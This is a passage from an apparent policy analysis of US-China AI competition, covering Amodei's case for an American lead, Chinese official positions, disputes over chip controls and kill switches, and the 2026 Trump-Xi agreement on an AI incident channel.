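However, Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", and a lead that keeps growing is not steady. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

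When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Tests have shown China months behind throughout the past year, yet American commentators keep warning that it is about to win. If a lead never feels safe, it will never provide the time that Amodei wants from it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restrictions on Chinese developers, since they compete with it.

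Amodei's argument therefore supports a modest lead if the United States uses it to slow down, but gives much less support to widening the gap without a stated limit. A modest, fixed lead is also close to what Aarne and Petrie mean by upholding the current balance, so the two positions could be reconciled if the US government were willing to say how large a lead it needs.

### What Beijing wants

Chinese officials treat AI as both a danger and a priority. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in an article that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political system. Chen named Claude and OpenAI's GPT as models that make it easier to find and exploit software flaws, according to Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026). China's top leaders have nevertheless called for faster AI development. *China narrowing AI gap with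 US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, presented the 3 per cent gap as the smallest on record.

Beijing has already objected to American controls inside chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. Transformer reported that the American tracking bill appeared to have added to the regulator's concerns. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or "kill switches", neither of which is needed for a location check, and argued that both were bad ideas.

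This dispute matters for the stronger flexHEG schemes because an operating licence that a foreign government can refuse to renew is effectively a kill switch. A mutual veto would give one to each side. Beijing has objected to a switch that Washington might control alone, but it is unclear whether it would accept one that both controlled. After the H20 episode, it would probably be very suspicious of any American device, and the jointly designed or duplicated processors described earlier would be close to a minimum requirement.

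China is also trying to rely less on American chips. In late September DeepSeek announced that it was working with Huawei on software for Ascend chips, and released part of that software publicly. It is moving its programs from CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, to Huawei's equivalent. The further this goes, the less Washington can achieve by building controls into Nvidia's products, and the more any agreement will depend on Beijing ordering Huawei to install the same controls.

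Chinese institutions call for limited cooperation. In September 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-backed think tank, proposed that the two countries develop shared terms for AI risks without sharing models or core technology. That would rule out sharing model weights and probably a joint project, but not necessarily a compute cap, which wouldn't require either side to hand over its technology.

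Beijing's view of American proposals is much less friendly. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development" and preserve American dominance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). This is propaganda, but it has some basis, since the plan asks for the largest possible lead over China.

### What the two governments have agreed

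Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026 and agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House announced the agreement, but it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

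Experts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, expected the channel to deal with accidents such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other about it. The experts did not expect talks on technological cooperation or comprehensive rules for AI.

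The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. A Voice of America report of November 2026 on the talks found no such commitment in any written statement.

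None of these accounts mentions parity, limits on compute or hardware verification. An incident channel could help prevent a war started by accident or misunderstanding, but it would not address a growing lead.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow for now. One obstacle to going further is that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. If the new controls widen the gap, Beijing may lose that confidence and become more interested in a guarantee, but Washington would then have a larger lead to give up.
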